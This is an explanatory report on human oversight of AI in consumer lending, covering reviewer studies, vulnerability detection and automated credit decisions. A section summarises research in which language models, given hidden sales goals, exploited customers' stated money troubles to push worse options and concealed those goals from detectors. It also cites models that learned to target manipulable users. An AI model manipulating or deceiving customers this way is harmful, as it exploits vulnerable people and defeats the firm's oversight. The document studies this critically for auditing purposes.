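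Green rejects both conclusions as general rules and asks how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. Green would let a reliable system decide alone, or nearly alone, when the decision needs little discretion, and would have people decide alone when it needs a lot and the system is unreliable. In the two mixed cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

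For a lender, moving a payment date by three days would probably fall into the first group. Deciding whether a bereaved borrower can keep her home might fall into the second, unless the lender had strong evidence that its system was reliable. Green would also require a public body to publish its evidence and get democratic approval before using the algorithm. A private lender has no electorate to give that approval, but a regulator could demand the same evidence.

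This argument casts doubt on the five autonomy levels, which make an approver at level 4 look safer than an observer at level 5. A firm whose approver approves everything may even monitor results less closely, because it thinks someone has already checked.

### Reviewers who know no more than the system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, 705 in banking and the rest in human resources.

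For the lending part, the researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play a game. Each player received a loan of 100 units, worth about €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The bankers then saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and picked one from each pair to lend to. They knew each borrower's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the borrowers they chose had repaid more.

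Some bankers chose without AI. Others received recommendations from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality, or from a "fair" one that ignored both. The researchers told the bankers who received the generic system's recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The fuller account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives the average number of units that the bankers' chosen borrowers paid back:

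| Bankers' group | Their own choices | If they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |

Bankers without AI did about as well as random choice, and AI recommendations did not improve their results. Across both professions, people picked the recommended candidate only about 55% of the time, even when the system recommended one candidate most strongly. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias.

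The advice still affected who was chosen, and participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, while the discriminatory system moved choices towards men and against Italians. The conference paper describes the result as discrimination against women, but one passage in the longer report describes only a smaller bias against men. Participants failed to filter out the system's bias and added some of their own, because their preferences continued to influence their choices whichever system they had.

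The experiment probably overstates the systems' advantage over the bankers. The systems were trained on data from the same 528 people the bankers judged, and the researchers did not test the systems on a separate group. A banker choosing between strangers in a game with a few euros at stake may also take less care than an underwriter with a real file.

A more important limit is that the researchers deliberately gave the reviewers and the systems the same information about each applicant. The reviewers could not phone the borrower or read a bank statement, so the result is most relevant to lenders whose reviewers see only the score and the fields that produced it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast among radiologists, whose performance improved on average with contextual information but not with AI predictions.

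Formal authority to override the AI may also have little effect inside a firm. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Reviewers have little chance to improve if they never learn which refused applicants could have repaid.

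### Reviewers who know something the system does not

Reviewers did better in a field experiment on trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay for goods later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that used one company's AI-generated credit scores and recommended limits for close to 500,000 customers. From December 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could use a slider to raise or lower a recommended limit if they had private information about the customer. The other half still saw only the model's recommendations.

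Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model and had a 13% larger fall in later payment defaults than the others. They moved credit between customers by making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more overall. Where they departed furthest from the model, they were more likely to have written a note about the customer in the previous year, which suggests they were using knowledge gained from dealing with the business.

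The improvement was mostly among private firms with neither published accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, the model did just as well without the suppliers' adjustments. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, suppliers with the slider had worse payment results, but their total orders grew much faster. They may have knowingly accepted riskier customers to win sales. A consumer lender that pays underwriters for the loans they approve could encourage similar overrides, and the borrower would bear much of the risk.

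The study covered loans to businesses and only about two months of results. Costello also served on the scoring company's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes the study good evidence that discretion can help when people have relevant information.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and algorithms together made better decisions than either alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so most of the gain came from correcting a small number of its mistakes. Too much disagreement, however, made decisions worse.

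Evaluators were best at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm if it seemed to contradict itself, for example by listing a steady income as a reason for refusal. Seeing its reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals. This qualifies Green's doubts about explanations, which may help when they expose a contradiction and mislead when they merely sound convincing. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, also found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company did best with both plentiful information and explanations, but the two studies have overlapping authors, so they are not fully independent.

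According to slides entitled *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made a Chinese small-business lender's decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers then returned to decide with the AI's recommendations. Using this lender's data, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers added more profit when decisions used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

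The German research institute HIIG gives two examples of information that might be useful in consumer lending: a temporary fall in income while someone receives parental benefits, and property that could secure the loan. The care worker's underwriter, who read her bank statements, may have known something like this. An underwriter who saw only her score would have been in much the same position as the Joint Research Centre's bankers.

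### High volume and rare errors

Reviewers of AI agents often have many actions to approve and little information about each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling computer files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both problems. These were software users, not bank employees, but an adviser asked to approve "update account status" would have the same difficulty if the screen did not show that the update would restart collection calls.

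*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this problem approval fatigue. People who grow used to confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. Its examples include a proposal from Microsoft to send only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. That would shorten the review queue, but it depends on the risk tiers to identify the right cases.

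Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews for every 10,000 cases. A lender that planned its staffing from the supplier's accuracy figure could therefore leave its reviewers with too little time.

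Reviewers may also have good reason to check less as a system improves. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled how better AI reduces people's incentive to make an effort, so that a more accurate system can produce worse results in combination with its reviewers. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on each case. Let κ be the average time needed to find a mistake that is present, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs somebody later if it slips through. Checking is worthwhile only while the system's error rate is above

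**κ / (c − R)**

In Lijo's example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it counts as a loss of 600 minutes. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the system improves from a 10% error rate to 2%, a well-informed reviewer spends less time checking each case, and about 0.85% of cases still go out with a mistake. The lender saves time, but customers are no safer until the system's own error rate falls below the threshold.

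The result depends on whether the reviewer counts the harm to the borrower or only their own extra work. If a missed mistake means only 60 minutes of extra work for the employee, the threshold for checking rises to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. That employee would have no reason to check a system that is wrong 5% of the time, even if each mistake does far more harm to a borrower. A firm can change this by making missed mistakes matter to the reviewer, but only if it finds those mistakes.

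Reviewers who trust the system too much look productive. In the same example, a reviewer who believes that mistakes are ten times rarer than they are would save about 12 minutes a case if the true error rate was above 8.5%, but the consequences of the missed mistakes would make the overall result worse by the equivalent of 33.5 minutes a case. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures in drafts by another AI. When given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. The result is a warning to firms that use one model to check another, but it doesn't show how people behave.

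Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the system's answer may reduce its influence. Green considers this one of the more promising remedies, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes 560 AI-supported assessments by pathologists who had already made their own estimates. They switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

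### In defence of the reviewer

Defenders of human review reply that it does more than catch errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU's AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in its account of fairness. Like the argument that a hearing matters in itself, this reply does not depend on error rates. But it supports only reviews in which someone listens to the customer, not those in which an employee approves a refusal in four seconds without contacting the applicant.

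Review may also discourage careless design. A supplier that knows underwriters will examine its model's reasons has to produce reasons they can follow, and may notice faults while doing so. Green objects that review allows careless design to continue because everyone expects the reviewer to fix the problem. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether corrections lead to changes in the software. If an adviser reports that the system misreads "off sick" and gets the software changed, the designers learn from the review, but if she can only correct one account at a time, her work hides the fault from them.

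The most practical reply is that reviewers may fail because their job is badly designed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, choosing reviewers with the expertise to evaluate the output, and not letting anyone who benefits from an approval grant it. A lender following this advice would not ask a collections manager with a monthly recovery target to approve the AI agent's repayment plans.

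The lending experiments support this reply, because a slider and a list of reasons changed how well people used their judgement. Green accepts that better design can help but doubts that it can solve the whole problem. Better review also costs money, because an employee who has time to read the file and phone the borrower handles far fewer cases. A lender that accepts this reply will therefore have to review fewer cases and choose them carefully.

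### Testing whether a review is real

The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee processes handled by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). A firm could offer several kinds of evidence that its oversight is adequate, but none is enough alone.

| Test | What would suggest a real review | What it can miss |
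|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers sometimes reject the system's answer | Whether they were right to reject it |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers catch mistakes that managers have planted | Real mistakes that are harder to spot |
| Time per case | Reviewers spend long enough to read the file | Whether they thought about what they read |
| Blind second decision | Reviewers reach similar results with and without the system's answer | Mistakes that people make either way |
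| Comparison with unreviewed cases | Reviewed cases end with fewer mistakes | Harm that is rare or slow to appear |

Override rates are the easiest measure of human review to collect and to misread. Suppose a system gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong. One reviewer overrides it 20 times, correcting 15 mistakes and spoiling five right answers, which leaves 30 mistakes. Another overrides it 40 times, always when it was right, which leaves 80. Judged by override rate, the second reviewer looks twice as independent, despite having doubled the system's errors. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. A lender worried about being judged this way might encourage its underwriters to disagree more often, whether or not they had a reason.

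Managers can plant errors to test whether reviewers notice mistakes, but the result depends on which errors they plant. Most reviewers would spot a monthly income of £90,000 on a care worker's application, but far fewer would question a plausible but wrong label on a text message. Reviewers who know about the test may also look harder than usual. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 68% to 99%. The firm must also remove any undetected planted errors before they affect customers.

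Time per case is better evidence of a sham review than of a real one. An employee who clears 100 files in a seven-hour day spends about four minutes on each, which is too short for a proper review if a file takes nine minutes to read. But a few difficult cases may raise the average even if the reviewer barely looked at the rest, and an employee whose manager tracks review times can leave a file open while doing something else.

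In a blind second decision, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the system's answer. If reviewers refuse 30% of a sample after seeing the recommendations and 18% without them, the system is influencing them, though the figures don't show whether it improves their decisions. A comparison with unreviewed cases comes closest to measuring the benefit in the referral formula, because it shows how many mistakes remain with and without review. A lender can run this comparison on small payment requests, but should not leave repossessions unreviewed for an experiment.

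Most of these tests also require knowing the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the unbiased true outcome is often uncertain, which makes it hard to prove that a system improperly influenced a reviewer. It adds that expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now. A lender sees whether the applicants it accepts repay, but not whether those it refused would have. It could find out more by accepting a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, at some risk to itself and to any borrower who then cannot repay.

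## Can firms tell which customers are vulnerable?

Vulnerable customers are an obvious priority when reviewing time is limited, because a mistake hurts them more and they are less likely to report it. A lender could let its AI system handle most cases alone and send every vulnerable customer to an adviser. That works only if the lender can tell who is vulnerable and has enough advisers to serve them.

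### Half of all adults

In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), which drew on 17,950 interviews, 49% of UK adults (26.4 million people) had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, down from 52% in 2022. Low resilience affected 26% of adults, a recent negative life event 20%, low capability 17% and poor health 9%. Many people fell into more than one group.

Vulnerability is even more common among people who would struggle to keep up loan repayments. The share was 76% among unemployed adults and 73% in households with incomes below £15,000, compared with 37% in households with £50,000 or more. MorganAsh, which supplies a tool for assessing vulnerability, used it to rate 99% of customers in the debt sector as vulnerable, according to Financial Reporter's *How are key sectors performing against FCA vulnerability benchmarks?* If this vendor's figure is roughly right, a collections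 department can't use the label to choose whom to help first, because almost every customer would have it.

A lender could set a higher bar for vulnerability, such as having characteristics under at least two of the FCA's four drivers. That applied to 37% of vulnerable adults, or about 18% of all adults. About 5% of all adults had characteristics under three or four drivers. Advisers could serve a group of that size more easily, but a customer whose husband died last week may have characteristics under only one driver and still need to speak to a person. The survey also leaves out some serious circumstances, including domestic abuse and poor literacy, so even the 49% figure excludes some vulnerable people.

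### Waiting for customers to say so

The simplest way to find vulnerable customers is to let them identify themselves. The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024) surveyed 1,500 people, including 1,000 in vulnerable circumstances. About four in ten of the vulnerable group had told at least one financial provider about their circumstances. Any single lender will know about fewer, because a customer may have told her bank but not the company that financed her car. The Independent reported on a separate survey, for Smart Money People, of 1,000 people whose situations in the past five years suggested vulnerability. It found that 68% of vulnerable customers had not told their providers.

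A quarter of the vulnerable people in the FCA's research felt uncomfortable explaining their situation to a provider. Embarrassment was one of the main reasons, at 37%, according to Financial Planning Today's *44% of vulnerable customers report negative experience*. Others feared they would get a worse deal. One man didn't tell his bank about his gambling addiction because he expected the bank to stop him gambling, and he wanted to deal with the problem another way. Some people aren't ashamed but see no point in telling providers. A woman with a heart condition thought it was none of her providers' business, and in Smart Money People's survey the main reason for not speaking up was the belief that it would make no difference.

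That belief is often mistaken. Of those who had told a provider about their circumstances, 58% in the FCA's research said the provider made changes as a result. In Smart Money People's survey, 52% of those who had disclosed said their treatment improved, while 13% said it got worse. These results may make firms' responses look better than they usually are, since people tend to speak up when they have an obvious reason to expect help, such as a redundancy that stops them repaying.

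The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (March 2025) reports that most firms found it hard to spot signs of vulnerability and encourage disclosure, particularly if they dealt with customers mainly online. The FCA had surveyed 725 firms in 2024 and asked 29 of them for more detail (*Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*). Most of the 29 could not show that they monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers effectively. Only 19% of consumers felt that their provider had encouraged them to disclose. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice but left its guidance unchanged, because the firms and consumer groups it consulted still found it useful.

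In an earlier FCA survey of the wealth sector, 49% of firms with retail stockbroking clients had not identified any vulnerable customers. Investors may be better off than most people, but even if only one in ten were vulnerable, the chance that a firm with 100 clients had no vulnerable customers would be less than one in 30,000.

A disclosure also has to reach the person or system that handles the customer next. Some banks kept staff notes in a central system so that customers did not have to repeat themselves, but call handlers at other banks did not check what colleagues had recorded. A blind woman told the FCA's researchers that her providers kept asking her to read out reference numbers. The care worker had also disclosed her illness, but her lender filed the message as a promise to pay.

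### Signs in payments and messages

Firms can also look for signs of vulnerability in data they already hold, and the FCA lists using AI for this as an example of good practice. The best evidence on payments comes from Lloyds Banking Group. In *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025) studied 16,742 customers who had given someone power of attorney, the legal authority to manage their money, and whose attorney later told the bank that they had lost the capacity to manage it themselves. The researchers matched these customers with 50,226 others on age, gender, income, number of transactions and the deprivation of their area, then compared the two groups on 344 indicators over the ten years before the attorney registered.

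Customers who later lost capacity differed from the others long before anyone told the bank. On average, they began spending more often on charity, insurance and household bills ten years before the bank was told, cut back on travel eight years before, and cut back on self-care, such as clothing, six years before. Signs of financial errors, such as lost cards and forgotten PINs, appeared about two years before.

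These are differences between groups, and the study does not estimate how accurately a bank could pick out one customer. For example, the share of people buying clothes was 9.1 percentage points lower in the affected group during the last five years, which is weak evidence about any individual. Suppose 50 of 1,000 older customers are losing capacity, and 49% of them bought no clothes, compared with 40% of the others. Flagging everyone who bought none would pick out about 25 affected customers and 380 unaffected ones. Combining many indicators should do better, but the paper does not test how much better.

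One of the largest differences was in attendance allowance, a benefit for people who need help with personal care. Payments of it were 29.8 percentage points more common in the affected group. This is a much stronger signal than clothing, but it appears only after a public body has recognised the need.

Text analysis looks for signs of vulnerability in what people write, such as a complaint that mentions a funeral. Speech analysis usually turns a call into text first, and may add clues such as long pauses or a strained voice. Australia's largest bank uses a text detector to find people who receive abuse in payment descriptions. In *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (2023), the best model combined features of the transaction and its text with scores for toxicity and emotion. Specialists in customer vulnerability check the cases it finds, and the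 bank regularly retrains the model on their verdicts. This lets the bank learn from mistaken flags, but less from abuse the model misses.

Even if a tool could detect abusive messages, that would not show that a similar tool can recognise bereavement or confusion. Insults are explicit, but a customer who writes "can we do this next month" may be ill, newly single or waiting for payday.

Vendors' figures need particular care. MorganAsh reports that its tool rates about 50% of customers as vulnerable across the firms that use it, close to the FCA's national figure. The match is reassuring about the total, but a tool that flagged half of customers at random would also reach 50%. To find out how many vulnerable people the tool catches and how many others it flags by mistake, a lender would have to speak to a random sample of customers, including those the tool had not flagged.

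### A detector at work on 100,000 accounts

An example with invented but fairly generous figures shows what a useful detector might achieve. A lender has 100,000 accounts in arrears, 40,000 of them held by vulnerable people. Its detector catches 70% of those 40,000 and correctly clears 85% of the other 60,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 28,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
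| Not vulnerable | 9,000 | 51,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 37,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies 79% of all accounts correctly, and three-quarters of its flags are correct, which is a decent result by the usual measures. But the lender must now pass 37,000 people to advisers, too many to treat as a small exception. It has also sent 12,000 vulnerable people to the most autonomous treatment, where they make up 19% of customers. Staff may be less alert to trouble there than before, because the lender believes it has already removed the people at risk.

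The lender can make the detector more sensitive. If the detector then catches 90% of vulnerable customers but clears only 60% of the others, it misses 4,000 vulnerable people instead of 12,000. It also flags 60,000 customers, 23,000 more than before, and 15,000 of those extra flags are wrong. If advisers' total hours stay the same, they would have about 40% less time for each flagged customer, which could undo much of the benefit.

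The customers a detection system misses are unlikely to be random. Trendl and colleagues could not track cash and left out customers who made fewer than six transactions a month, so their study provides the least evidence about people who live mainly on cash. The Australian researchers said they were working on better coverage of foreign languages. A system that analyses text also has nothing to analyse if an overwhelmed borrower has stopped replying. In each case, the system has little data on the customer for reasons that may be connected with the vulnerability itself.

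### A rule that needs no detector

The alternative is to lower the AI's autonomy for every customer at the steps that can do most harm, such as refusing forbearance or going to court. Suppose 10,000 accounts in the same portfolio reach such a step each year, and 4,000 of them belong to vulnerable people. If the lender relied on the detector, 1,200 of those 4,000 would face the decision without human review. If advisers had to approve every such decision in advance, none would, and advisers would review 10,000 cases instead of 37,000.

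The rule also means that customers don't have to prove they are vulnerable. Someone will look at a borrower's file without her having to disclose her depression or the lender having to guess at it.

Its weakness is that 36,000 vulnerable customers never reach one of those steps in the year, and smaller harms can build up before they do. The care worker's reminders would not have counted as one of those steps. A lender can reduce this problem with safer defaults for everyone, such as pausing reminders for a week after any reply that isn't a plain payment date. That pause would have helped her even if no software had worked out that "off sick" meant illness. It would also delay contact with some borrowers who only wanted more time, at some cost to the lender.

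A detector can still be useful on top of these protections. An adviser might ring flagged customers early, while everyone keeps the same safeguards at the dangerous steps. A vulnerable customer the detector misses would then go without the early call but could still get a human decision. If the lender later removed the safeguards for unflagged customers to save money, the 12,000 missed customers would lose their only chance of a human decision.

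### Earlier help or a lasting label

One argument for detection is that safeguards at the last step come too late for many people. Mills expects continuous monitoring to let firms step in sooner when customers get into difficulty, without waiting for a periodic review. The Lloyds study suggests that a bank might be able to prompt customers to arrange power of attorney several years before their first missed bill. This could be valuable because people can grant it only while they still have capacity, and just 15% of UK adults have done so. However, a bank could send the same information to every customer over 60 without deciding who might have dementia.

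Supporters also argue that people may tell a machine what they would be ashamed to tell an adviser. This is plausible, since many people cite embarrassment as a reason for not disclosing. The FCA's researchers found that responsive webchat could build trust among younger customers and those with social anxiety, and they heard from people whose human adviser had seemed to be reading from a script. But none of this shows that people disclose more to AI, and shame is only one obstacle. People who fear that disclosing will get them a worse deal have the same reason to stay silent if software keeps the record. In the survey for the Mills Review, only 21% of AI users trusted AI to handle personal information responsibly.

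Privacy law is another difficulty, because many signs of vulnerability concern health, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions based on health data. Receiving attendance allowance shows that someone needs care, and a flag reading "possible dementia" is a statement about health even if it is wrong. Lloyds customers had agreed to the use of their anonymised data for research. Monitoring named customers for signs of cognitive decline would be a different use, and many might object.

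A lender can avoid some of this by recording what a customer needs, not the cause. After one woman's hearing aid failed during a call, her bank began emailing her a summary of each conversation. Staff can act on the note "send summaries", which reveals much less than a diagnosis would if the wrong person saw it. Recording the need is easier when the customer has explained the problem. If a detector infers illness from spending, it provides only a suspected cause, and someone still has to ask the customer what would help.

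Critics also worry that a flag meant for support will affect prices and refusals. In the FCA's research, 25% of vulnerable consumers said a provider had turned them down for a product they thought suitable, compared with 11% of others. This does not show that flags caused the refusals, since people with low incomes or existing debts are more likely to fail a fair affordability check. Mills still warns that some customers could pay more or lose access because a model uses patterns linked to disadvantage rather than legitimate risk. Even if a lender keeps its support notes out of its credit model, the model may identify the same people from their transactions. To check whether these customers are treated worse, the lender would have to compare prices and refusals for flagged and unflagged customers of similar risk.

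### When a system uses the weakness

An adviser who knows that a customer is anxious can speak to them more kindly, but a sales system could use the same knowledge to sell to them more effectively. Mills describes this as a distinctive risk of AI. Firms already steer customers with defaults, prompts and deliberate friction, but AI could learn which works best on each person, adapt it during the conversation and draw on that person's immediate circumstances. An assistant might appear neutral even though the firm has optimised it for sales. Customers who only approve or observe what their own AI agent does may be less likely to notice this steering, although Mills adds that an independent agent could also filter out manipulative prompts.

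Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models behave this way in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, in areas such as finance, insurance and housing, and first asked each of 15 models which option it recommended. They then gave the model an instruction, hidden from the customer, to get the customer to take the other option. The customer's message included either a sign of vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or a matching sentence that stated the opposite. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time when it had no hidden goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

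Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The plain version of the instruction named only the goal, with no mention of vulnerability. Under that version, nine open models used the customer's situation as leverage 10.4 percentage points more often when the customer said money was tight than when the customer said money was no issue. For the newest Gemini model in the test, the increase was 21.6 points. With customers short of money, the models' most common tactic was to say that the cost was really a saving or an investment.

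The behaviour varies between models. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most about 2% of replies. Another, GPT-5.4-mini, often promoted the goal but was less likely to exploit customers who said they were short of money. A lender can therefore reduce the risk by testing models before it chooses one. The conversations were synthetic and one message long, and the researchers did not measure whether customers would have followed the advice. But they cite an earlier experiment with real people in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful.

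A system can also learn to target vulnerable customers without being instructed to sell. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Williams and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to win users' approval learned to target the people most open to manipulation. Similarly, if a lender rewarded an agent for the amount customers agreed to pay, the agent could learn that frightened people agree sooner, and it would learn this more easily if it could see which customers were flagged as vulnerable.

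Auditors can detect some exploitative pushes from the conversations alone. The best detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained distinguished them from ordinary salesmanship with 83% accuracy when given both the customer's message and the reply. General-purpose models acting as judges reached at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on messages from vulnerable customers than on the matched messages, possibly because comforting and manipulative sentences share many words. When the assistant had been instructed to hide its goal, the detectors were barely able to identify whether a push came from a firm's instruction. A regulator with access to the lender's instructions could check this directly, and the researchers suggest that platforms could require businesses to register such goals.

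### Customers who cannot or will not use AI

Every method that learns from chats and clicks works best on people who use digital services. In the survey for Mills, 45% of adults saw no benefit in using AI for day-to-day finances, and 24% said nothing would encourage them to use it. That 24% were generally older and on lower incomes. Others may be unable to use AI because of a disability, low confidence or a language barrier. Mills warns that these customers could face less choice or worse service if services become AI-first by default, and wants firms to keep offering alternatives.

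According to the FCA, at least 51% of adults with characteristics under all four drivers of vulnerability found customer service calls difficult and confusing because of a health condition, compared with 3% of those with none. A lender that telephones every flagged customer would therefore be using a channel that many of the most vulnerable struggle with. It would do better to offer every customer a choice of a call, a letter, a written chat with a person or a meeting, without asking them to explain their choice.

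## Credit: which lending decisions a system may take alone

Lenders automated credit decisions early, so researchers have had time to compare the results with those of human underwriters. Their evidence mostly supports letting software approve ordinary loans. It is much weaker on refusals, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### From application to decision

The care worker's application for £6,000 might go through these steps, most of them within seconds:

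1. Software compares her identity details with outside records and looks for signs of fraud. A mismatch may mean an impostor, or only that she moved house last month.
2. It obtains her credit report and calculates a score.
3. It estimates affordability, meaning whether she can make the payments and still cover rent, food and other essentials. A good score doesn't settle this, because some people never miss a payment but keep up by eating less or borrowing elsewhere.
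4. It applies the lender's policy rules, such as a ban on lending to anyone who went bankrupt in the past year. These override the score.
5. It approves the application, refuses it or refers it to an underwriter.

In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) describes the last step in processing a loan application at American car lenders. Software approves applicants with clean histories and stable finances, and rejects those with bad credit records or heavy debts. It refers an application to a credit analyst if the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if the data are incomplete or inconsistent, for instance when a Social Security number doesn't match an address.

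Analysts cannot see every factor behind the software's recommendation and judge each case independently under the lender's guidelines. This may limit automation bias. They can ask the dealer to clarify doubtful information, notice that an old bankruptcy still lowers the score of someone whose finances have recovered, or question an income that looks too high for the job. They can also approve a loan on conditions, such as a larger deposit, a cheaper car or a co-applicant.

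American mortgage systems divide the work between software and people differently. Khoei explains that the software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, returns either "Accept" or "Caution". The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, uses a system that returns "Accept" or "Refer". In each case the unfavourable answer sends the application to a person, so the software can pass an application but cannot reject one. "Accept" means only that the loan meets the buyer's or insurer's rules.

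### Where the referral threshold sits

Suppose a lender earns £300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £2,700 on one that defaults. If d is the chance of default, the expected profit is (1 − d) × £300 − d × £2,700, which is zero when d is 10%. A lender that cared only about profit would refuse everyone above that level, because it would expect to lose money on them as a group, even though almost nine in ten applicants just above it would have repaid.

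The same figures show which cases are worth referring to an underwriter. Among applicants with a 2% risk of default, whom the software approves, an underwriter who could tell exactly who will default would save £2,700 in one case in 50, or £54 per case on average. Among applicants with a 40% risk, whom the software refuses, she would earn £300 from each of the six in ten who would repay, or £180 per case on average. Real underwriters do much worse, so the table assumes that they achieve a tenth of these amounts. It also assumes that a review costs £15.

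| Risk of default | Software's decision | Value of a perfect review | Value of a real review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | £54 | £5.40 | Automate |
| 10% | Break-even | £270 | £27 | Refer |
| 40% | Refuse | £180 | £18 | Refer |
| 70% | Refuse | £90 | £9 | Automate |

On these assumptions, review saves the lender more than it costs when an applicant's risk of default is between about 6% and 50%. Most of this range lies above the cutoff for refusal, so even a lender concerned only with its own profit has a reason to review many of the applicants it would turn down. The calculation leaves out what applicants lose from a wrong refusal and what borrowers lose from a default. Including either would widen the range.

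In practice, credit score thresholds don't strictly separate the loans that software decides from those that people decide. Khoei found that at Nissan's finance company, the share of loans decided by software jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. People still decided many loans above these scores, and software decided many below them, because the software also considers debts, the car and the size of the deposit.

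Underwriters seem to concentrate on medium-risk loans. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) found that managers at a commercial lender made most of their adjustments to the scorecard's ratings on these loans. Some adjustments corrected for differences between industries that the scorecard handled badly, but others reflected personal habits. Fairly simple machine learning could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Much of what looked like judgement therefore followed a pattern that a better scorecard could have included.

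### Do automated decisions beat human ones?

The car-loan experiment in *Rise of the Machines* gives the clearest comparison because an American lender assigned 140,000 applications at random to either software or a human underwriter. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly steady.

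This counts against the common idea that software should handle easy cases and people hard ones. The researchers suggest that people struggle to weigh so many factors at once, and that some had a personal incentive to approve poor loans. The lender's underwriters earned commission, and the gap between them and the software was wider at thresholds where their interests conflicted most with the lender's. Some of the software's advantage therefore came from a bad pay scheme, which the lender could have changed without automating anything.

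The experiment also measured success from the lender's side. The software charged higher interest rates, which added to profits at borrowers' expense. The researchers could follow only the loans the lender made, so they could not tell whether software or people wrongly refused more applicants.

Khoei tested what happened when conditions changed suddenly, using nearly 180,000 loans from Nissan and Volkswagen whose borrowers had scores close to the thresholds. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. Underwriters reacted to the crisis by lending less against each car and for shorter periods, while the software continued much as before.

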